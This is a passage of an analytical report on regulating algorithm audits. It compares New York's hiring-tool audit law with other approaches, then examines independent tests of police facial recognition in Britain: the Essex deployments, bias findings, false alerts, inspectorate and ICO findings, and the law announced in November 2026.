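Supporters of detailed duties can point out that the prescribed ratio made the audits comparable. Gerchick and colleagues could combine the results of 11 auditors, covering software from 22 vendors, in one dataset. The studies of sepsis software had no prescribed metric and are much harder to compare. A precise duty is also easier to enforce. A regulator can prove that an employer has no audit from the past year, but would struggle to prove that a provider's accuracy was not "appropriate". Most of the New York reports would probably not exist without the law.

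The same ratio is also an argument for leaving the choice of metrics to each sector. New York City's rules divide scores at the median, although employers don't select people that way, and auditors will keep using the median until the city changes the rules. Legislators are poorly placed to choose metrics for sepsis, passport gates and job applications. Specialists already test these systems in different ways for good reasons, and they can revise a standard when a better method appears. A detailed rule may also encourage people to do only what it requires. Nearly every auditor in New York examined only the groups listed in the law.

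Voluntary standards have a different weakness in that organisations can ignore them without penalty. The sheriff's office in Oregon, for example, used no threshold despite Amazon's advice. Guidance works best for deployers who already want to find problems, but regulators need to worry more about those who don't.

The FDA's change plans are a compromise in which the maker proposes methods and pass marks for a particular product and the regulator checks them. Checking each application takes expert staff and time. A city department that didn't use its own workbook could hardly do this for thousands of employers, but a specialist regulator, such as the watchdog Britain plans for police use of face recognition, might manage it for one sector.

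The worst failures in New York came from a scope that employers could interpret for themselves, the lack of a public register and weak enforcement. A better metric would not fix any of these problems. They suggest that the law should specify who is covered, how often they must test, what they must publish and who checks it. A sector body should set the metrics and sample sizes and review them every few years.

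Gerchick and colleagues recommend that employers register an audit with the regulator before they use a hiring tool, and that old audits stay available. They warn that many of their recommendations would be hard to carry out, partly because experts disagree on how to audit. A register would not require them to agree. It would add paperwork for small employers, but they could share the cost of examining the software itself and each add a short check of how it works on their own applicants. If the law also covered every tool that scores or screens applicants, no matter how much weight the employer gave it, a missing audit would then be evidence of a violation.

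## Police facial recognition in Britain, examined on all four points

British police use facial recognition in two main ways. In live facial recognition, they point cameras at a public place, and software compares each passing face with a watchlist of people they want to find. In retrospective facial recognition, they take a picture of an unknown person, perhaps from CCTV or a doorbell camera, and search for that face among photographs on file. A government factsheet, *Police use of facial recognition* (2025), lists a third kind, operator-initiated facial recognition, in which an officer photographs someone face to face to check who they are.

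The two main uses, retrospective and live, differ greatly in scale. The Home Office's *Summary* (2025) of a test of the national search algorithm reports about 25,000 retrospective searches of the Police National Database a month. Each search covers about 19 million photographs taken at police stations, whereas a live watchlist in Essex has about 2,000 faces.

### Two tests of the Essex software

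Essex Police has used live facial recognition regularly since August 2024, with software from Corsight. The software raises an alert when it gives two faces a similarity score of at least 55 out of 100. Two independent teams tested it, and both published their results in March 2026.

Matt Bland and Jacob Verrey of the University of Cambridge had actors walk past working police cameras in Chelmsford. The National Physical Laboratory's *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Corsight Apollo 4 Live Facial Recognition* (2026) is a technology test because it used recorded video. The video came from five earlier police deployments, in which actors, extras and police cadets had walked through the crowd. Biometric Update's *Evaluations of Corsight live facial recognition follow Essex Police pause* gives the identification rate from the Cambridge test.

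| | Cambridge | National Physical Laboratory |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 188 | 401 |
| Footage | Chelmsford, February 2025 | London and Cardiff, July and August 2022 |
| Thresholds examined | Several, including 55 | 35 to 70 |
| Participants correctly identified at 55 | 50.7% | 89.3% |
| Black participants compared with white participants at 55 | About 10 points higher | 3.2 points higher |
| Was the difference by ethnicity statistically significant? | Yes | No |
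| False alerts | Six people misidentified | Seven alerts at 55, involving three people |

Field conditions probably explain much of the difference in identification rates. The Laboratory's footage came from bright summer days, and participants were told not to look down at their phones. Their watchlist pictures were taken the same day, in even light. Even so, the identification rate ranged from 84% on one day in Oxford Street to 93% on another at Piccadilly Circus, a slightly wider range than the Laboratory found between demographic groups.

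Detective Superintendent Stephen Jennings (2026) writes in *Equality impact assessment*, the force's own account of the system, that real watchlist photographs can be several years old. The 89% figure is therefore probably too high for ordinary use.

The force had an earlier sign of this. On 19 October 2024 in Southend, the software raised five alerts, four of them correct. Staff later replayed the footage with the threshold at 40 and got four more alerts, which appeared to show people on the watchlist. If those four alerts were correct, the live system had missed at least half of the people on the watchlist who walked past.

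### Why only one study found a significant gap

Both studies found that the software recognised Black men on the watchlist more often than any other group. The two results differ less than they appear to, because a small difference in scores changes recognition rates more when many people score near the threshold.

Suppose scores follow a bell curve and the software tends to score Black people on the list slightly higher. A shift large enough to raise identification from 50% to 60% would raise it from 89% to only 93%. If Cambridge's ten-point gap is real, the Laboratory should have found a gap of about four points, and it found 3.2.

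The Laboratory's results also show that statistical significance depends on more than the size of a difference. Black participants' identification rate was 3.2 percentage points above white participants' at thresholds of both 40 and 55. The difference by ethnicity was significant at 40 (p = 0.043) but not at 55 (p = 0.23), because individual results varied more at the higher threshold.

The gap was wider among men, with 94.3% for Black men and 86.5% for white men. The Laboratory compared all six combinations of sex and ethnicity at once and found no significant difference (p = 0.15). Comparing just these two groups, using the Laboratory's averages and standard errors, gives a p-value of about 0.002, or about 0.04 after correcting for the 15 possible pairs. The Laboratory's result is therefore weak evidence that the gap doesn't exist. Some of the gap may come from the setting, since more Black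 participants attended on the day at Piccadilly Circus, when the cameras did best.

People also disagree about whether such a gap is unfair. Bland told reporters that an offender who walks past the Essex cameras is more likely to be identified if they are Black, which "warrants further investigation". Essex Police's paper on the tests, *Live Facial Recognition*, says that the main national concern has been false alerts, and that neither study found these disproportionate.

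That reply omits a result that Wilding and Booth report in *Essex police pauses facial recognition camera use after study finds racial bias*. Four of the six people misidentified in the Cambridge study were Black, compared with a quarter of the participants. If each had a one-in-four chance of being Black, at least four of the six would be Black about 4% of the time. The Cambridge report also describes chance alone as an unlikely explanation. Jennings, summarising the results at a threshold of 55, says there was no disparity in incorrect identification. Both accounts could be correct if some of the six errors occurred at lower thresholds, but the public still needed to know about those errors.

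### Why the force paused and resumed

The force stopped its deployments on 26 August 2025 and has given two reasons. Its paper on the tests mentions only the Cambridge results. Jennings also describes three false alerts in the preceding nine days:

- On 18 August, the watchlist picture was a tiny file of 1.9 kilobytes, which the software should have refused.
- On 23 August, the picture was of reasonable quality and the score was 55.19, barely above the threshold. The two people looked alike.
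- On 26 August, the picture was a large file showing a missing child from the side, and the score was 75.46.

The last case shows a gap in the test data. The Laboratory filled its watchlist with custody photographs, but a police force looking for a missing child has to use whatever picture the family can provide. No false alert in the Laboratory's test scored above 61, so raising the threshold to 61 would have prevented all of them, but it would not have prevented the false alert in this case.

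In the first case, the force traced a false alert in October 2024 to a thumbnail image, and Corsight changed the software to reject such pictures. Jennings writes that this will prevent a repeat, but ten months later the software accepted an even more obvious example. A simple test with a few bad pictures would have found the fault sooner.

During the pause, Corsight raised the minimum face size that the software accepts in watchlist and camera images. That should help with thumbnails, but it does not exclude side views. Corsight also says it has changed the algorithm to reduce the disparity in identification.

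The county's Data Ethics Committee (2025) advised the force to consider both studies and to ask the two teams together why their results differed. It also recommended a plan for regular testing. Paul Taylor, the Police Chief Scientific Adviser, advised against a threshold below 50 outside exceptional cases, and against one above 55 because the police would miss more offenders. The force kept its threshold at 55 and resumed using facial recognition in April 2026.

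Keeping the threshold at 55 is reasonable given the evidence about false alerts. The Cambridge study had suggested a lower threshold, and the force accepts that this might reduce the disparity in correct identifications. But in the Laboratory's data, the gap between Black and white participants stayed at three or four points at every threshold from 40 to 63.

There is less evidence for the changed software. The committee's minutes suggest that Corsight made its adjustments after both tests, which would mean neither team measured the new version. Jennings's list of key dates includes no retest.

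The force had American test results from 2022 and had run its own two-day trial with police officers in July 2024. Big Brother Watch, a campaign group, therefore went too far when it accused the force of taking the company's claims at face value and deploying a system it "had not even tested". But no independent team had tested the software on British streets before the launch. The force had also said it would use a threshold of at least 0.6, a figure that Computer Weekly traced to the Laboratory's test of another company's algorithm.

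### How the threshold changes the disparity

The national database algorithm has a more serious problem than the Essex software because its disparity involves false matches. The National Physical Laboratory's report on it, *Facial Recognition Technologies*, is dated October 2025, and the Home Office published it that December. At the setting police use, the algorithm returned the right person in more than 99% of searches for people in the database. In what the Home Office calls "a limited set of circumstances", it was also more likely to wrongly include people from some demographic groups in its results.

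The Home Office's summary does not name those groups or give their error rates. It also leads with a figure that applies only when the person police are looking for is on file. When that person is not on file, as with a burglar who has never been arrested, every face the algorithm returns belongs to someone else.

The Laboratory's test of the Essex software shows how a disparity can appear at one threshold and not at another. The watchlist had 180,000 faces. The false alert rates below are the share of walks past the camera by participants not on the watchlist that triggered an alert.

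| Threshold | 40 | 45 | 50 | 55 | 60 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct identifications, all participants | 95.4% | 93.8% | 91.7% | 89.3% | 86.7% |
| False alerts, white participants | 0.30% | 0.12% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| False alerts, Asian participants | 3.27% | 0.71% | 0.20% | 0.10% | 0% |
| False alerts, Black men | 3.14% | 1.76% | 0.59% | 0.20% | 0% |
| False alerts, Black women | 10.24% | 5.02% | 2.67% | 0.83% | 0.33% |

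At a threshold of 40, Black women had false alerts more than 30 times as often as white participants. Raising the threshold from 50 to 55 cut the number of false alerts from 21 to 7 and lowered the correct identification rate by only 2.4 percentage points.

The Laboratory found no significant difference in false alerts at 55, but it had only seven to compare. The group averages imply that one Black woman had five of them in ten walks, and that one Asian man and one Black man had one each. She presumably resembled somebody on the list. A test with 60 Black women can't show how common such resemblances are, so the result doesn't establish that the risk is equal across groups.

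The Laboratory also expects a watchlist one-tenth as long to produce about one-tenth as many false alerts. It calls the software equitable if any significant difference between groups has a negligible effect on people, and it considers national guidance suggesting fewer than one false alert per 1,000 faces scanned. At a threshold of 50, Black women would have about one false alert per 375 faces scanned with a watchlist of 18,000, which fails, and one per 3,750 with a watchlist of 1,800, which passes. Their risk relative to other people's is the same in both cases.

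Essex's lists are near the shorter length, which supports the force's position. But the Laboratory's list had roughly equal numbers of Asian, Black and white faces, and the Laboratory notes that the make-up of a list can change which groups get false alerts. The force does not normally record the ethnicity of people on its watchlists, so it can't tell how well the Laboratory's figures apply to them.

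### Arrests, false alerts and faces scanned

Police forces usually report three numbers on their use of live facial recognition. The figures for Essex Police after its pause come from Corsight, as reported in Biometric Update's *Essex Police resume Corsight AI LFR with 57 arrests, no false matches*. The Metropolitan Police ran a pilot with fixed cameras in Croydon, south London, and British Transport Police ran a separate trial on the railways.

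| | Faces scanned | False alerts | Arrests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Essex, before the pause | 2,586,230 | 4 | 120 |
| Essex, after the pause | 353,000 | 0 | 57 |
| Croydon, October 2025 to March 2026 | Almost 500,000 | 1 | 173 |
| British Transport Police trial | Over 500,000 | 1 | 0 |

Croydon and the railway trial had almost the same rate of false alerts, but Croydon led to 173 arrests and the railway trial to none. The false alert rate is therefore a poor measure of how useful a deployment is. Arrests depend on who is on the watchlist, whether those people pass the camera and whether officers are nearby to stop them. If a trial leads to no arrests, it may be that no wanted person walked past or that the software missed everyone who did.

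None of the three numbers measures how many people the system misses. Counting them requires sending people of known identity past the camera, as both Essex studies did.

Dividing a count of false alerts by millions of faces also makes the evidence look stronger than it is. Before the pause, Essex had one false alert per 650,000 faces. It has had none in the 353,000 faces scanned since April, but there would be a 58% chance of that even at the old rate, so the result doesn't show that the repairs worked.

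The Laboratory's figures imply about 45 false alerts over the first period, but the force recorded four. The estimate is very uncertain because most of the Laboratory's false alerts involved one person, and the force's count may include the same passer-by many times. Still, an auditor would want to know whether operators dismissed other false alerts without recording them.

The force's published numbers also contain errors. Essex Police says on its website that the four false alerts came from "more than 108,000 faces", which is about one twenty-fourth of the total in Jennings's assessment. It equates a risk of less than 0.2% with fewer than one false alert in 57,000 faces, which would be about 0.002%. It blames poor-quality pictures for all four false alerts, although Jennings describes one picture as reasonable and says another was well above the recommended file size.

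Arrests can make a system look successful without showing that it reduced crime. The Home Office's *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026) says that recorded crime in the Croydon area fell by 10.5% from the previous year, and offences linked to violence against women and girls by 21%. Without a similar area for comparison, nobody can tell how much of the fall the cameras caused. Statewatch's *England police use of facial recognition technology growing rapidly* reported that the Metropolitan Police had not released the full evaluation, so outsiders could not check the false alert count either. According to Big Brother Watch, the Cambridge researchers found no noticeable effect on crime during or after the Essex deployments.

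Even a correct alert may lead to a stop that achieves little. At the 2026 Notting Hill Carnival, police used facial recognition to stop 86 registered sex offenders and arrested seven for breaching their conditions. A table of arrests and false alerts would leave out the other 79 stops, which police may think worthwhile as a deterrent.

### The officers who check the matches

Both kinds of search depend on people to catch the software's mistakes. In a live deployment, an operator compares the two faces before officers approach anyone. For a search of the national database, a trained user reviews the possible matches, and an investigator then looks for other evidence. Police treat a match as intelligence (a lead to follow up), not as evidence.

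The Essex record is not very reassuring about the first check. Officers approached or stopped the wrong person after at least three of the four recorded false alerts, so by the operator measure used earlier, they accepted at least 75% of wrong alerts. Four cases are far too few for a reliable rate, and in two of them the people did look alike. The Laboratory's test can't supply a better rate, because it deliberately left out operators' decisions.

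Another entry on the force's website, for one deployment since the pause, lists no incorrect alerts but one incorrect intervention. Officers may have stopped the wrong person after a correct alert, or the table may contain a mistake. An auditor would have to check the original record to find out.

The police inspectorate for England and Wales, HMICFRS, examined retrospective searches in a report published on 11 November 2026. CaraComp's *Facial recognition technology* (2026), an article from a company that sells face recognition, gives the number of searches involved as 291,341, or nearly a year's worth at the Home Office's monthly rate. Bot Mutiny's *UK Facial Recognition Wrongful Arrest Risk, HMICFRS* (2026), drawing on *The Guardian*, lists the main findings:

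- Some investigators did not know that results were intelligence and needed further enquiries before any enforcement action.
- Some did not always look for enough supporting evidence, and in a small number of cases officers relied too heavily on a match.
- Some users searched with blurred pictures or pictures containing several faces.
- The algorithm was more likely to flag people from ethnic minorities wrongly.
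- Police had kept custody photographs that they should have deleted.

These findings weaken the Home Office's main response to the Laboratory's results. In December 2025 the department argued that trained users and investigators protect the public from the algorithm's bias, and police reissued their training and guidance. The inspectors found that some investigators did not understand the rule this protection depends on.

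Wilding and Booth describe how police arrested a man for a burglary in a city 100 miles away, which he had never visited, after retrospective facial recognition software confused him with another man of South Asian heritage. The inspectors' findings don't show how often such mistaken arrests happen. To estimate that, an auditor could take a random sample of searches, including those that led to no further action, and trace each one from the picture to the final decision.

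The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which enforces data protection law, audits whether forces handle personal data lawfully, not whether their software is accurate. It audited Essex in November 2025 and gave the force a "reasonable" assurance rating for live recognition and a "high" one for retrospective searches, although Essex had by then paused live deployments over possible bias. The ICO also gave a "reasonable" rating to Leicestershire, which uses only retrospective searches, and told the force to give its data protection staff technical training and to document its use of the national database in its policy.

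The ICO has also recommended that every force test routinely for bias, including bias from the watchlist. Local Government Lawyer's *Police forces must make sure there is clear senior oversight* reports that the ICO's audits of a sample of forces showed mixed compliance. Emily Keaney, the ICO's deputy commissioner, accepts that live facial recognition can help detect crime. In Infosecurity Magazine's *ICO Urges Police to Improve Data Governance in Facial Recognition Rollouts*, she warns that more forces are adopting it with no experience of using it in public places, and that a false match can lead to a wrongful accusation or arrest.

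The public seems to share some of these priorities. The ICO's *Why data protection lies at the heart of responsible police use* (2026) describes a survey in which 53% of people named accuracy as a top factor in regulating police use, 35% named officers' training and 33% named safeguards against bias. According to Parliament's research office, POST, Home Office research in 2025 found that 64% of the public supported police use and 11% opposed it.

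### What prompted each test

Police added face searches to the national database in 2013 and upgraded them in 2021. The Home Office did not commission the Laboratory's test until winter 2023, when it was also planning a large increase in searches. When the results appeared, police had been running the searches for about 12 years.

In the ICO's *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025), Keaney said the regulator had heard about the bias only the week before, despite regular contact with the Home Office and police. The finding then led the Home Office to ask HMICFRS for an inspection.

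Before testing live recognition, the Metropolitan Police and South Wales Police already knew from American tests that their algorithm performed well. They went to the Laboratory to learn how it performed in operational conditions, according to *Operational Testing of Facial Recognition Technology*. Jennings places this work after the Bridges case, a legal challenge to South Wales Police. The Laboratory later used the same footage for Essex, which made the two companies' products easier to compare, but the video was already three years old.

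Essex acted sooner than the national database's managers did. Its Cambridge test took place six months after regular deployments began, and the report became public 13 months after the test. The force says it tested because of national guidance and its legal duty to consider equality. But false alerts prompted its most revealing checks, including the replay of the Southend footage. The force has now promised to review alerts, stops and outcomes by age, sex and ethnicity every quarter. These reviews could reveal a pattern in wrongful stops, but not in which people the cameras miss.

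The Laboratory tested the replacement for the national database algorithm before police could use it, which is some improvement. A second government *Summary* (2025) reports that this algorithm, made by Idemia, has settings that combine high accuracy with no significant difference between groups, and says it will be monitored in use. In November 2026 the Home Office described a new algorithm for retrospective searches as "without bias". The summary doesn't support so strong a claim, because an algorithm that shows no significant difference between groups at one setting may show one at another.

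Forces cannot adopt the new algorithm until 2027. If they keep making 25,000 searches a month with the old one, they will have made more than 300,000 between the publication of the Laboratory's results and the first replacements.

### The law announced in November 2026

On 4 November 2026 the Home Office announced a law for police use of face recognition, to replace what it calls a "patchwork" of existing rules. Police would have to base each use on intelligence and keep it proportionate, using the technology only when they believe wanted people could be in the area. Independent testers would have to check the technology for bias by age, sex and race. A new watchdog would advise on standards and could, in extreme cases, seek a court injunction to stop a force from using it.

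The supporters quoted in the announcement expect the law to strengthen public trust in a tool that works. Neil Basu, a former head of Counter Terrorism Policing, calls live recognition a "massive step forward" and sees an officer's final decision as a safeguard. Campaigners doubt that such checks are enough. Big Brother Watch thinks live recognition has no place in a democracy. Computer Weekly's *Civil society* (2026) reports that digital rights groups wrote to the Home Office in June with the human rights protections they consider the minimum for the new law.

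The announcement leaves most practical questions about testing to a code of practice, which the government will write in consultation with the watchdog. The announcement sets no interval between tests and no maximum error rate, and doesn't require a new test when a supplier changes its software. If the code requires only one test before purchase, Essex could comply without anyone testing the version it now uses.

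The code will also have to specify whether tests cover the officers as well as the technology. The announcement requires independent tests of the technology, but the inspectorate's most worrying findings concern people who misunderstood its results or failed to check them. Even with an algorithm that has equal error rates for every group, a force could arrest the wrong person because an investigator took a match as proof.

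The watchdog's powers are similarly uncertain. An injunction may suit a force that refuses to comply, but it is a slow remedy for a fault that causes three false alerts in nine days. Essex stopped its own deployments on the day of the third false alert. The announcement does not say whether the watchdog could order another force to stop during an investigation.
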